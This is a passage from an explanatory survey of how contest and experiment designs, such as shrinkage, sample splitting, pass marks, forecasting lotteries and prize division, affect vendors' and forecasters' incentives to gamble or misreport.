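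Reserving users for the second sample leaves fewer to help decide what to launch. If the company reserves a fraction γ of users, and the threshold is at most two standard errors, it keeps at least a fraction 1 − γ of the best value it could get with the whole sample. A company that reserves 20% of users therefore loses at most 20% of that value.

The researchers simulated a company with 1,600 possible changes, 200,000 users and at least 500 users per test. Most changes were slightly harmful and a few were very valuable. The table shows how much of the best attainable value the company lost.

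| What the team knows | Usual reward | Sample splitting, 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact true effects | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| True effects with some error | 42.1% | 11.6% |

These results assume that teams care only about their average reward. An estimate from a fifth of the users has more than twice the standard error of one from all of them, so a team that dislikes risk might avoid even good tests. The researchers did not try the scheme with real teams.

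Their other proposal keeps all users in one sample and charges the team $\sigma\varphi(c)/\sqrt b$ for each test, whether or not the change launches. The charge equals what a worthless change would earn by luck on average, so on average a worthless change now earns nothing and a harmful one loses money. In the example, the 100 worthless tests would earn the team nothing on average, and the good change would be the better choice.

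Soumalias and colleagues call this shrinkage, but the charge is the same whatever the estimate. The scheme also overpays for small improvements. At the 5% level, a change whose true effect is tiny compared with its standard error earns the team up to 5.6 times what the company expects to gain. The team may therefore favour several small improvements over one large one, and the researchers can guarantee the company only about 18% of the best attainable value. They did not simulate this scheme, so the typical loss could be much smaller.

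### When only first place pays

All three repairs correct a contestant's expected reward, but in a winner-take-all contest only the chance of coming first matters.

Coey and Hung (2022), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, note that if all estimates are equally noisy, posterior means produce the same ranking as raw estimates, whatever the prior. Shrinkage then changes nobody's chance of winning. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the winner, and choosing the highest posterior mean gives the firm the highest expected value.

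A firm that wants the best chance of finding the truly top contestants may need another rule. *Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2013) finds that raw estimates favour noisy units, while the usual Bayesian alternatives discount those units too much for this purpose. It instead ranks units using the probability that each one's true value is high. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) also finds that such probabilities select better than posterior means when precision varies.

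Suppose the firm in the original vendor example expects vendors' true averages to have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, and knows each campaign's variance. The table compares the weaker vendor's chances when it knows its own average and its rival's.

| Contest | Score | Natural campaign wins | Gamble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, 1 customer each | Raw average | 6.3% | 22.8% |
| Far behind, 1 customer each | Posterior mean | 1.0% | 0.5% |
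| Close contest, 144 customers each | Raw average | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| Close contest, 144 customers each | Posterior mean | 8.1% | 17.8% |

With one customer, the firm shrinks the gamble's result so heavily that the vendor does better by playing honestly. With 144, the firm shrinks the averages very little because they are precise, and the gamble is again the better choice. For a vendor with a given true average, extra noise widens the distribution of posterior means until the standard error reaches τ, and narrows it after that. Shrinkage therefore protects the firm less in a larger test.

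The variance penalty does even less here. When each vendor has one customer, subtracting the penalty from every score would leave the distant vendor with a 21% chance if it gambled and 6% if it didn't. The penalty would have to be about 97 times as large to remove the reason to gamble, and it would then sharply lower the score of any good vendor whose results happened to vary.

If the firm picks the vendor using the first sample, fresh data can correct its estimate of the winner but comes too late to affect who gets the contract. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer customers to base the choice on. If the firm used only half of the 144 customers per vendor in the close contest to choose, the gamble's chance of winning under raw scoring would rise from 23.7% to 30.6%.

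The loss occurs even when nobody games the test. If two vendors' averages differ by 1, each customer's outcome has a standard deviation of 4, and each vendor has 50 customers, the firm picks the wrong vendor 11% of the time, according to a formula from Berman and colleagues. If the firm uses only half the customers to choose, the error rate rises to 19%.

Fresh data does help against a contestant that tests many versions and enters the luckiest. If a vendor with ten equally good versions must choose one before the firm compares it with an equally good rival using only data from new customers, the vendor's chance of winning falls from 91% to 50%.

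### When contestants do not know their own quality

The vendors in the last table knew their true averages. In Kessler's model, teams choose a test before they know how good their ideas are, and this reverses who benefits from noise. By Kessler's formula, the posterior mean from such a test is normally distributed around the prior mean. If two contestants' ideas have prior means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the first wins a contest for the higher posterior mean with probability

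$$P_1=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),\qquad s_i=\frac{\tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\tau_i^2+\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Noise now reduces $s_i$. An underdog wants a precise test because the result might show that it is better than expected, while a favourite would prefer the firm to learn nothing.

Suppose the prior means are 5 and 4, and τ is 2 for both. The favourite wins 64% of the time if both tests are precise (σ = 0.5), and 69% of the time if its own test is almost uninformative (σ = 10). The expected true value of the firm's choice falls from 5.67 to 5.39. The firm can control how many customers each vendor gets, but a favourite may still be able to make its result noisier by running an erratic campaign.

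A more ambitious idea has a larger $s_i$, so ranking by posterior mean still rewards an underdog for gambling on its true effect. Suppose the favourite has a prior mean of 5 and τ = 1, and every test has σ = 1. The underdog has a 16% chance of winning with an idea that has a prior mean of 4 and τ = 1, but a 35% chance with a wilder idea that has a prior mean of 3.5 and τ = 4.

This gamble helps the firm, even though the wilder idea is worse on average. The expected true value of the winner rises from 5.08 to 5.94, because the firm sees the result before it chooses and can reject a failure. But the gain depends on the effect lasting. If a campaign succeeds because of a passing fashion, the benefit the firm saw in the test won't last.

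### Choosing what a test can reveal

Contestants sometimes design the whole test, not just its precision. *Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) models two applicants who each have a project that is either good or bad. Neither applicant knows whether their project is good, and each designs a test whose result everyone sees. The funder then supports the project that is more likely to be good, provided that probability meets a minimum.

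As that minimum approaches zero, this becomes a General Lotto game with probabilities in place of outcomes. Applicants can spread the possible results as they like, provided the average probability after the test equals the probability before it.

Suppose the projects have a 40% and a 20% chance of being good. In equilibrium, the favourite's test changes its chance to a value drawn evenly from between 0% and 80%. The underdog's test shows that its project is bad half the time, and otherwise gives a value drawn from the same range in the same way. The funder gets a good project 47% of the time, compared with 40% without tests and 52% if both tests revealed the truth.

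The favourite avoids an uninformative test here because a predictable result is easy to beat, as in the earlier General Lotto examples. In general, Boleslavsky and Cotton find that applicants facing a stronger rival choose tests that are at least as informative.

Competition can therefore improve the evidence. If the funder could support both projects and required a 50% chance of success, an applicant with a 40% chance would design a test that raised the estimate to exactly 50% four times out of five and lowered it to 0% otherwise. The funder would gain nothing on average from seeing the result. The funder does better if it can support only one project, unless both look very promising at the start.

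Better tests may also affect the projects themselves. In a related working paper, Boleslavsky and Carlin find that more informative evaluation tends to make designers invest less in quality.

### Pass marks and who takes part

In research on strategic hypothesis testing, a regulator sets a pass mark instead of choosing a winner. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes a drug company that must run a costly trial to win approval. The standard of evidence affects the company's behaviour as well as the regulator's errors.

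Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the company decide whether to run a trial and how many patients to include. The company knows how effective its drug is. A drug exactly as good as existing treatment passes with probability α, the significance level, however large the trial. The company therefore runs the smallest trial allowed, and takes part only if α is at least

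$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{cost of the smallest trial}}{\text{revenue if approved}}.$$

If α is below this critical level, only companies with good drugs take part, so the regulator makes no false approvals. Raising α to that level allows more good drugs to be approved without approving bad ones. For a cancer drug with about $5 billion in revenue, Hossain and colleagues put the critical level between 0.1 and 0.2, well above the usual 0.05. The critical level is lower for drugs with higher revenue, because a larger payoff makes a trial worth running even when approval is unlikely. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, replace the single threshold with a menu of tests and payoffs, designed so that each company's choice reveals its private information.

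The threshold works here because each trial costs the company money. In Soumalias and colleagues' model, the team pays nothing for a failed test, so no threshold can stop it from testing worthless changes.

A firm could charge vendors to enter its contest, but a vendor's chance of winning would still depend on which campaign it ran. Suppose the contract is worth 100 to the distant vendor in the original example, and entry costs 10. The vendor has a 6% chance of winning with its natural campaign, so it would stay out if that were its only option. Gambling raises its chance to 23%, so it would enter and gamble.

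## Can lotteries and different prizes remove the incentive to gamble?

With every score discussed so far, the top-scoring contestant wins the whole contract, so a contestant that is behind has a reason to gamble. An experimenter can change how prizes depend on scores instead of changing the score itself.

### Why the chance of winning must be a straight line

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and a contestant can choose any distribution of outcomes with a given mean. Let W(x) be its chance of winning if its outcome is x. An outcome of x for certain has the same mean as a gamble that yields 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. If the contestant is to care only about its mean, these two options must give it the same chance of winning:

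$$W(x)=(1-x)\,W(0)+x\,W(1).$$

This is a straight line. Any curve in it would reward either gambling or playing safe at the expense of the mean.

When the highest score wins, W is a step, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the rival's score. In the General Lotto game W becomes straight, but only because the rivals gamble. The experimenter can make it straight by drawing lots. With two contestants, let contestant 1 win with probability

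$$P_1=\frac12+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

If the contestants' expected scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the better one wins 55% of the time. Each can improve its chance of winning only by raising its expected score. But 55% is little better than a coin toss, and more data doesn't raise it, because averaging over a million units leaves the expected scores at 0.6 and 0.5.

### Lotteries for forecasters

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to forecasting contests. A forecast's score is 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.79 by reporting 70% and only 0.70 by reporting 100%. Reporting honestly therefore gives the highest expected score, but it doesn't always give the best chance of getting the top score.

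*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she reports 100% instead, she wins half the time.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking the winner can make honest forecasts strictly better than false ones only if it is partly random. Without randomness, a report can affect the choice of winner in only finitely many ways, but there are infinitely many probabilities to report, so some false reports must do as well as the truth.

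Their first mechanism, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), gives forecaster i a winning probability of

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right),$$

where n is the number of forecasters and $R_i$ is forecaster i's score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with the gap between their score and their rivals' average. With two forecasters this is the lottery above. Subtracting the rivals' average keeps forecasters honest because they can't influence it. Dividing each score by the total would not, because the total depends on what happens.

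ELF works even if the events are correlated, but it is poor at finding the best forecaster. With n forecasters, it never gives anyone more than a 2/n chance of winning, so a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no rule that keeps forecasters honest does better.

The second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the forecaster with the most points wins the contest. Forecasters do strictly best by reporting honestly if they believe that the events are independent and that learning about one event would tell them nothing about their rivals' forecasts on another. If the events really are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

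### How many events the lotteries need

The original analysis guaranteed a good choice only if the number of events grew roughly with n², where n is the number of forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues reduced this to n log n and showed that I-ELF can't do better. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster wins only 2% of the points on average. If the other 99 are always certain and always wrong, each still wins almost 1%, and with few events one of them is likely to win more points than the perfect forecaster by luck.

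Another lottery, called multiplicative weights, picks each forecaster as the winner with probability proportional to $e^{\eta Q}$, where Q is the forecaster's total score and η is a small number the experimenter chooses. Because η is small, one event barely changes anyone's chances, so a forecaster's chance of winning is almost linear in the score for that event. Forecasters then have little to gain from dishonesty. Any report that differs from the forecaster's belief by more than 4η is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

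The table shows how many independent events are enough to pick a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best with 95% probability, according to the formulas of Frongillo and colleagues. They measure accuracy as 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. For multiplicative weights, η is 0.0025, which keeps every sensible report within one percentage point of the forecaster's belief.

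| Forecasters | Highest score wins, all honest | I-ELF | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, so a typical contest may need far fewer events. The number of events required scales the same way with the number of forecasters under multiplicative weights as under the highest-score rule, but the guarantee for multiplicative weights still requires over 100 times as many. A 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. Its winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled what his competitors would submit.

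Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, find that their guarantee for this family of lotteries needs still more events when the events are correlated. If each event may be strongly correlated with up to b others, the guarantee needs about b² times as many events, or 100 times as many when b = 10.

Under the ordinary highest-score rule, forecasters can gain from misreporting even when there are many events. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that this happens when one forecaster is much better than the rest. That forecaster improves their chance of winning by moving their forecasts towards the others', which protects their lead.

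*WOMAC* (2025) scores forecasters against an estimate of each event's true probability, made from the forecasts themselves, instead of against what happened. If the organiser knew the true probabilities, Alice could report 50% and win. The paper proves that honest reporting would then be an equilibrium for a wide range of beliefs, but in practice the organiser has only the estimate.

### Turning profits into points

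The point system can also be adapted to experiments. The following design is a derivation from the straight-line argument, not a result that Witkowski and colleagues prove. The firm sets the lowest and highest profit a customer can produce, a and b, and rescales each profit y to

$$x=\frac{y-a}{b-a}.$$

It then gives the vendor a point for that customer with probability x. The vendor with the most points wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

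A customer worth 0.6 for certain produces a point 60% of the time, and so does a customer worth 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. Each customer produces a point with probability equal to the campaign's scaled mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If a vendor runs one campaign for all its customers and their results are independent, its number of points has a binomial distribution that depends only on this mean. A higher mean therefore improves the vendor's chance of winning against any number of rivals and with any number of customers, so the design is incentive-compatible without any large-sample approximation.

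It also improves with more data, unlike the single lottery. The table shows how often a vendor with a scaled mean of 0.6 beats one with 0.5.

| Customers per vendor | Single lottery | Point count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 55% | 67% |
| 100 | 55% | 92% |
| 400 | 55% | 99.8% |

With 100 customers, the weaker vendor wins about 8% of the time. If it switches to a gamble with a mean of 0.45, its chance falls to about 2%, however much spread the gamble adds. Showing vendors their running totals doesn't restore the incentive to gamble, because one more point can only help a vendor, whether it is ahead or behind.

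This design adds noise. A point is always 0 or 1, so its variance is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the scaled mean, and no distribution between 0 and 1 with that mean can have a larger variance. The design removes the reason to gamble by giving every campaign as much variance as the most extreme gamble would. If both vendors' scaled profits have a standard deviation of 0.2, the point count needs about six times as many customers as the plain average to choose as reliably between honest vendors.

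Even when vendors game the plain average, the firm can be more likely to pick the better vendor with it than with the point count. In the same example with 100 customers, switching to an all-or-nothing campaign with a mean of 0.45 raises the weaker vendor's chance of winning under the average from 0.02% to only 0.3%. By the normal formula, no gamble within the bounds gives the weaker of two vendors a better chance under the average than honest play gives it under the point count, because no gamble has more variance than the points do. The advantage of the point count is that vendors run the campaigns they would run under contract, so the firm can use their actual profits to estimate what the winner is worth.

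The firm must also draw the points only once. If it repeated the draw many times and averaged the counts, the added luck would cancel out and the firm would again be ranking by average profit.

### When the point count fails

The design breaks down if a vendor can make its customers' results rise and fall together, as with the earlier slogan that works on everybody or on nobody. If the slogan has a 50% chance of success, the weaker vendor gets either 100 points or none and wins half the time, instead of 8% of the time. Even a slogan with a 10% chance of success would beat honest play, although it would lower the vendor's mean from 0.5 to 0.1. This tactic doesn't work against the single lottery, which depends only on expected scores, but using that lottery would put the firm back at 55%.

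A vendor can also gain by treating its customers unequally. Suppose the stronger vendor can earn the maximum from 58 chosen customers and the minimum from the other 42. It then gets exactly 58 points and wins 94% of the time, compared with 92% for its natural campaign, which has a higher mean. The vendor can't do this if it must treat all its customers alike. The tactic also doesn't help if the vendor can improve its result with each customer without taking anything from the others.

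A lottery can also reward gambling if its bounds exclude possible losses. Suppose the firm assumes that profits lie between 0 and 20, and records any loss as 0. A vendor that earns 9 from every customer gets a point from each with probability 0.45. A vendor with an equal chance of gaining or losing 20 on each customer gets a point with probability 0.5, although its expected profit is zero. With 100 customers, the second vendor wins about 76% of the time.

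Wide bounds are safer but make the test less informative. Doubling the range halves the gap between the vendors' scaled means, so the firm needs about four times as many customers to detect it. Witkowski and colleagues also advise setting tight bounds when forecasters predict quantities such as monthly demand.

### Rewarding more than one rank

An experimenter can reward several ranks instead of using the size of the scores. Even a firm with only one contract can do this, by drawing the winner at random from the top few vendors. To a vendor that cares only about its chance of getting the contract, a fair draw among the top five is equivalent to five equal prizes.

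With two contestants, such prizes don't affect gambling. If first place is worth $R_1$ and second place $R_2$, a contestant with probability P of coming first expects

$$R_2+(R_1-R_2)P.$$

As long as first place is worth more, the contestant chooses whichever action makes P highest, exactly as in a winner-take-all contest.

With three contestants, a second prize can help. In the earlier example from Hvide and Kristiansen, weak contestants gamble when only first place counts, and the experimenter selects a strong contestant 66.5% of the time. Suppose the experimenter instead draws the winner at random from the top two. If the others play safe, a weak contestant reaches the top two 42% of the time by playing safe and 20% by gambling, so it has no reason to gamble. The experimenter then selects a strong contestant 68.8% of the time. Ignoring who came first loses some information, but here the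 loss is smaller than the benefit of discouraging gambles.

*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* finds that in contests such as university admissions, a more relaxed selection rule can reduce risk-taking without lowering the quality of the winners, if there are enough applicants for each place.

In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang work out how the division of prizes affects Seel and Strack's betting contest when all contestants are equally good. The table applies their formulas to ten contestants who each start with 10 and bet at fair odds.

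| Equal prizes for | Highest possible outcome | Average of first place | Average of fifth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 100 | 52.6 | 2.2 |
| Top 2 | 50 | 39.5 | 4.6 |
| Top 5 | 20 | 19.8 | 11.7 |
| Top 7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| Top 9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

The average over all ten contestants is 10 in every row, because the bets are fair. Sharing the prizes makes contestants stop sooner, which brings their outcomes closer together. If the bets lose money on average, stopping sooner reduces their losses, so equal prizes for all but last place produce the highest average. If the bets are profitable, the winner-take-all contest produces the highest average.

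An experimenter who cares only about the best result should always choose winner-take-all, even when the bets lose money. An experimenter who wants to maximise the fifth-place result with fair bets should instead reward the top seven, although rewarding the top six is almost as good.

### Penalties for coming last

*Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009) proposes keeping the prize for first place and adding a penalty for last. In its model, contestants choose both effort and risk, and taking extra risk wastes resources. Gilpatric finds that with both a prize and a penalty, the organiser can control effort and risk separately.

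Penalizing last place can remove the incentive to gamble. Suppose three equal vendors have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. If one doubles its standard deviation, its chance of coming first rises from 33% to 40%, and so does its chance of coming last. With a prize of 100 for first place and no penalty, this raises its expected payoff by about 6. With a prize of 50 and a penalty of 50 for coming last, its expected payoff doesn't change.

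If effort raises the vendor's mean by 0.1, its chance of coming first rises by about 3 percentage points and its chance of coming last falls by about 3, which is worth about 3 under either scheme. For equal contestants, the sum of the prize and the penalty therefore determines the reward for effort, and the difference between them determines the reward for risk.

This balance fails when a contestant is far behind. Suppose one vendor's mean is 2 below that of each of its two rivals. Raising its standard deviation from 1 to 3 lowers its chance of coming last from more than 84% to less than 74% and makes first place more likely. The weakest vendor already had the most reason to gamble, and a penalty for coming last then gives it another. Vendors may also refuse to enter a contest in which they could owe money.

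Penalties can also serve a different purpose, increasing effort. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2012) show in *Carrots and Sticks* that, depending on how ability is distributed, punishing the worst contestants can produce more effort than rewarding the best, even if punishment is costly.

### The case for winner-take-all

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) seems to support the opposite policy, giving the whole prize budget to the winner. In its model, identical contestants choose how hard to work and can add any fair gamble to their output, as long as the total never falls below zero. For a wide range of effort costs, no other division of a fixed budget produces more effort on average.

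The result is weaker when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, because how the prizes are divided then has no effect on effort. As in the General Lotto game, an extra unit of output is worth 1/(nx) to each of n contestants whose average output is x, however the organiser divides a total prize of 1. If effort x costs x², its marginal cost is 2x, so each of ten contestants chooses the x at which 2x = 1/(10x), which is about 0.22.

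The table compares this with a contest in which output equals effort, so contestants must vary their effort at random instead of gambling.

| Prizes | Average effort without gambles | Average effort with gambles |
|---|---|---|
| All to first place | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Equal for all but last place | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Sharing the prize raises effort considerably when contestants can't gamble, because it reduces this wasteful variation. If they can gamble, sharing doesn't change average effort, so an organiser who faces such costs can share the prizes just to make output less variable.

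Winner-take-all is strictly better when extra effort gets easier over some range, for example once a contestant has learned a skill. But Kim and colleagues note that if extra effort always gets harder and taking risks is itself a burden, winner-take-all would produce less effort than any other way of dividing the prizes. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) find that when contestants can't control how much luck affects their results, winner-take-all maximises effort if extreme luck is rare, but sharing prizes does better if it is common.

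These studies recommend different prizes largely because their organisers want different things. In Kim and colleagues' model, the organiser wants to maximise average output, and the contestants are identical, so it can't choose the wrong contestant. In many of their cases, winner-take-all also maximises the highest output, which suits a firm that commissions several designs and uses only the best. Gilpatric's organiser wants total output without wasteful risk, so it adds a penalty. An organiser that dislikes variable output, such as a funding agency that supports a whole field, has a reason to share prizes whatever the cost of effort.

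A firm choosing a vendor for next year wants to identify the best contestant, so high effort during the test is of little use if the ranking is unreliable. According to Kim and colleagues, Fang and Noe (2022) find that less competitive promotion policies reduce risk-taking and improve selection when contestants differ in ability. The firm can apply this by choosing the winner by lottery from the top few vendors, but only if it has at least three vendors and can accept that the top-ranked one may lose.
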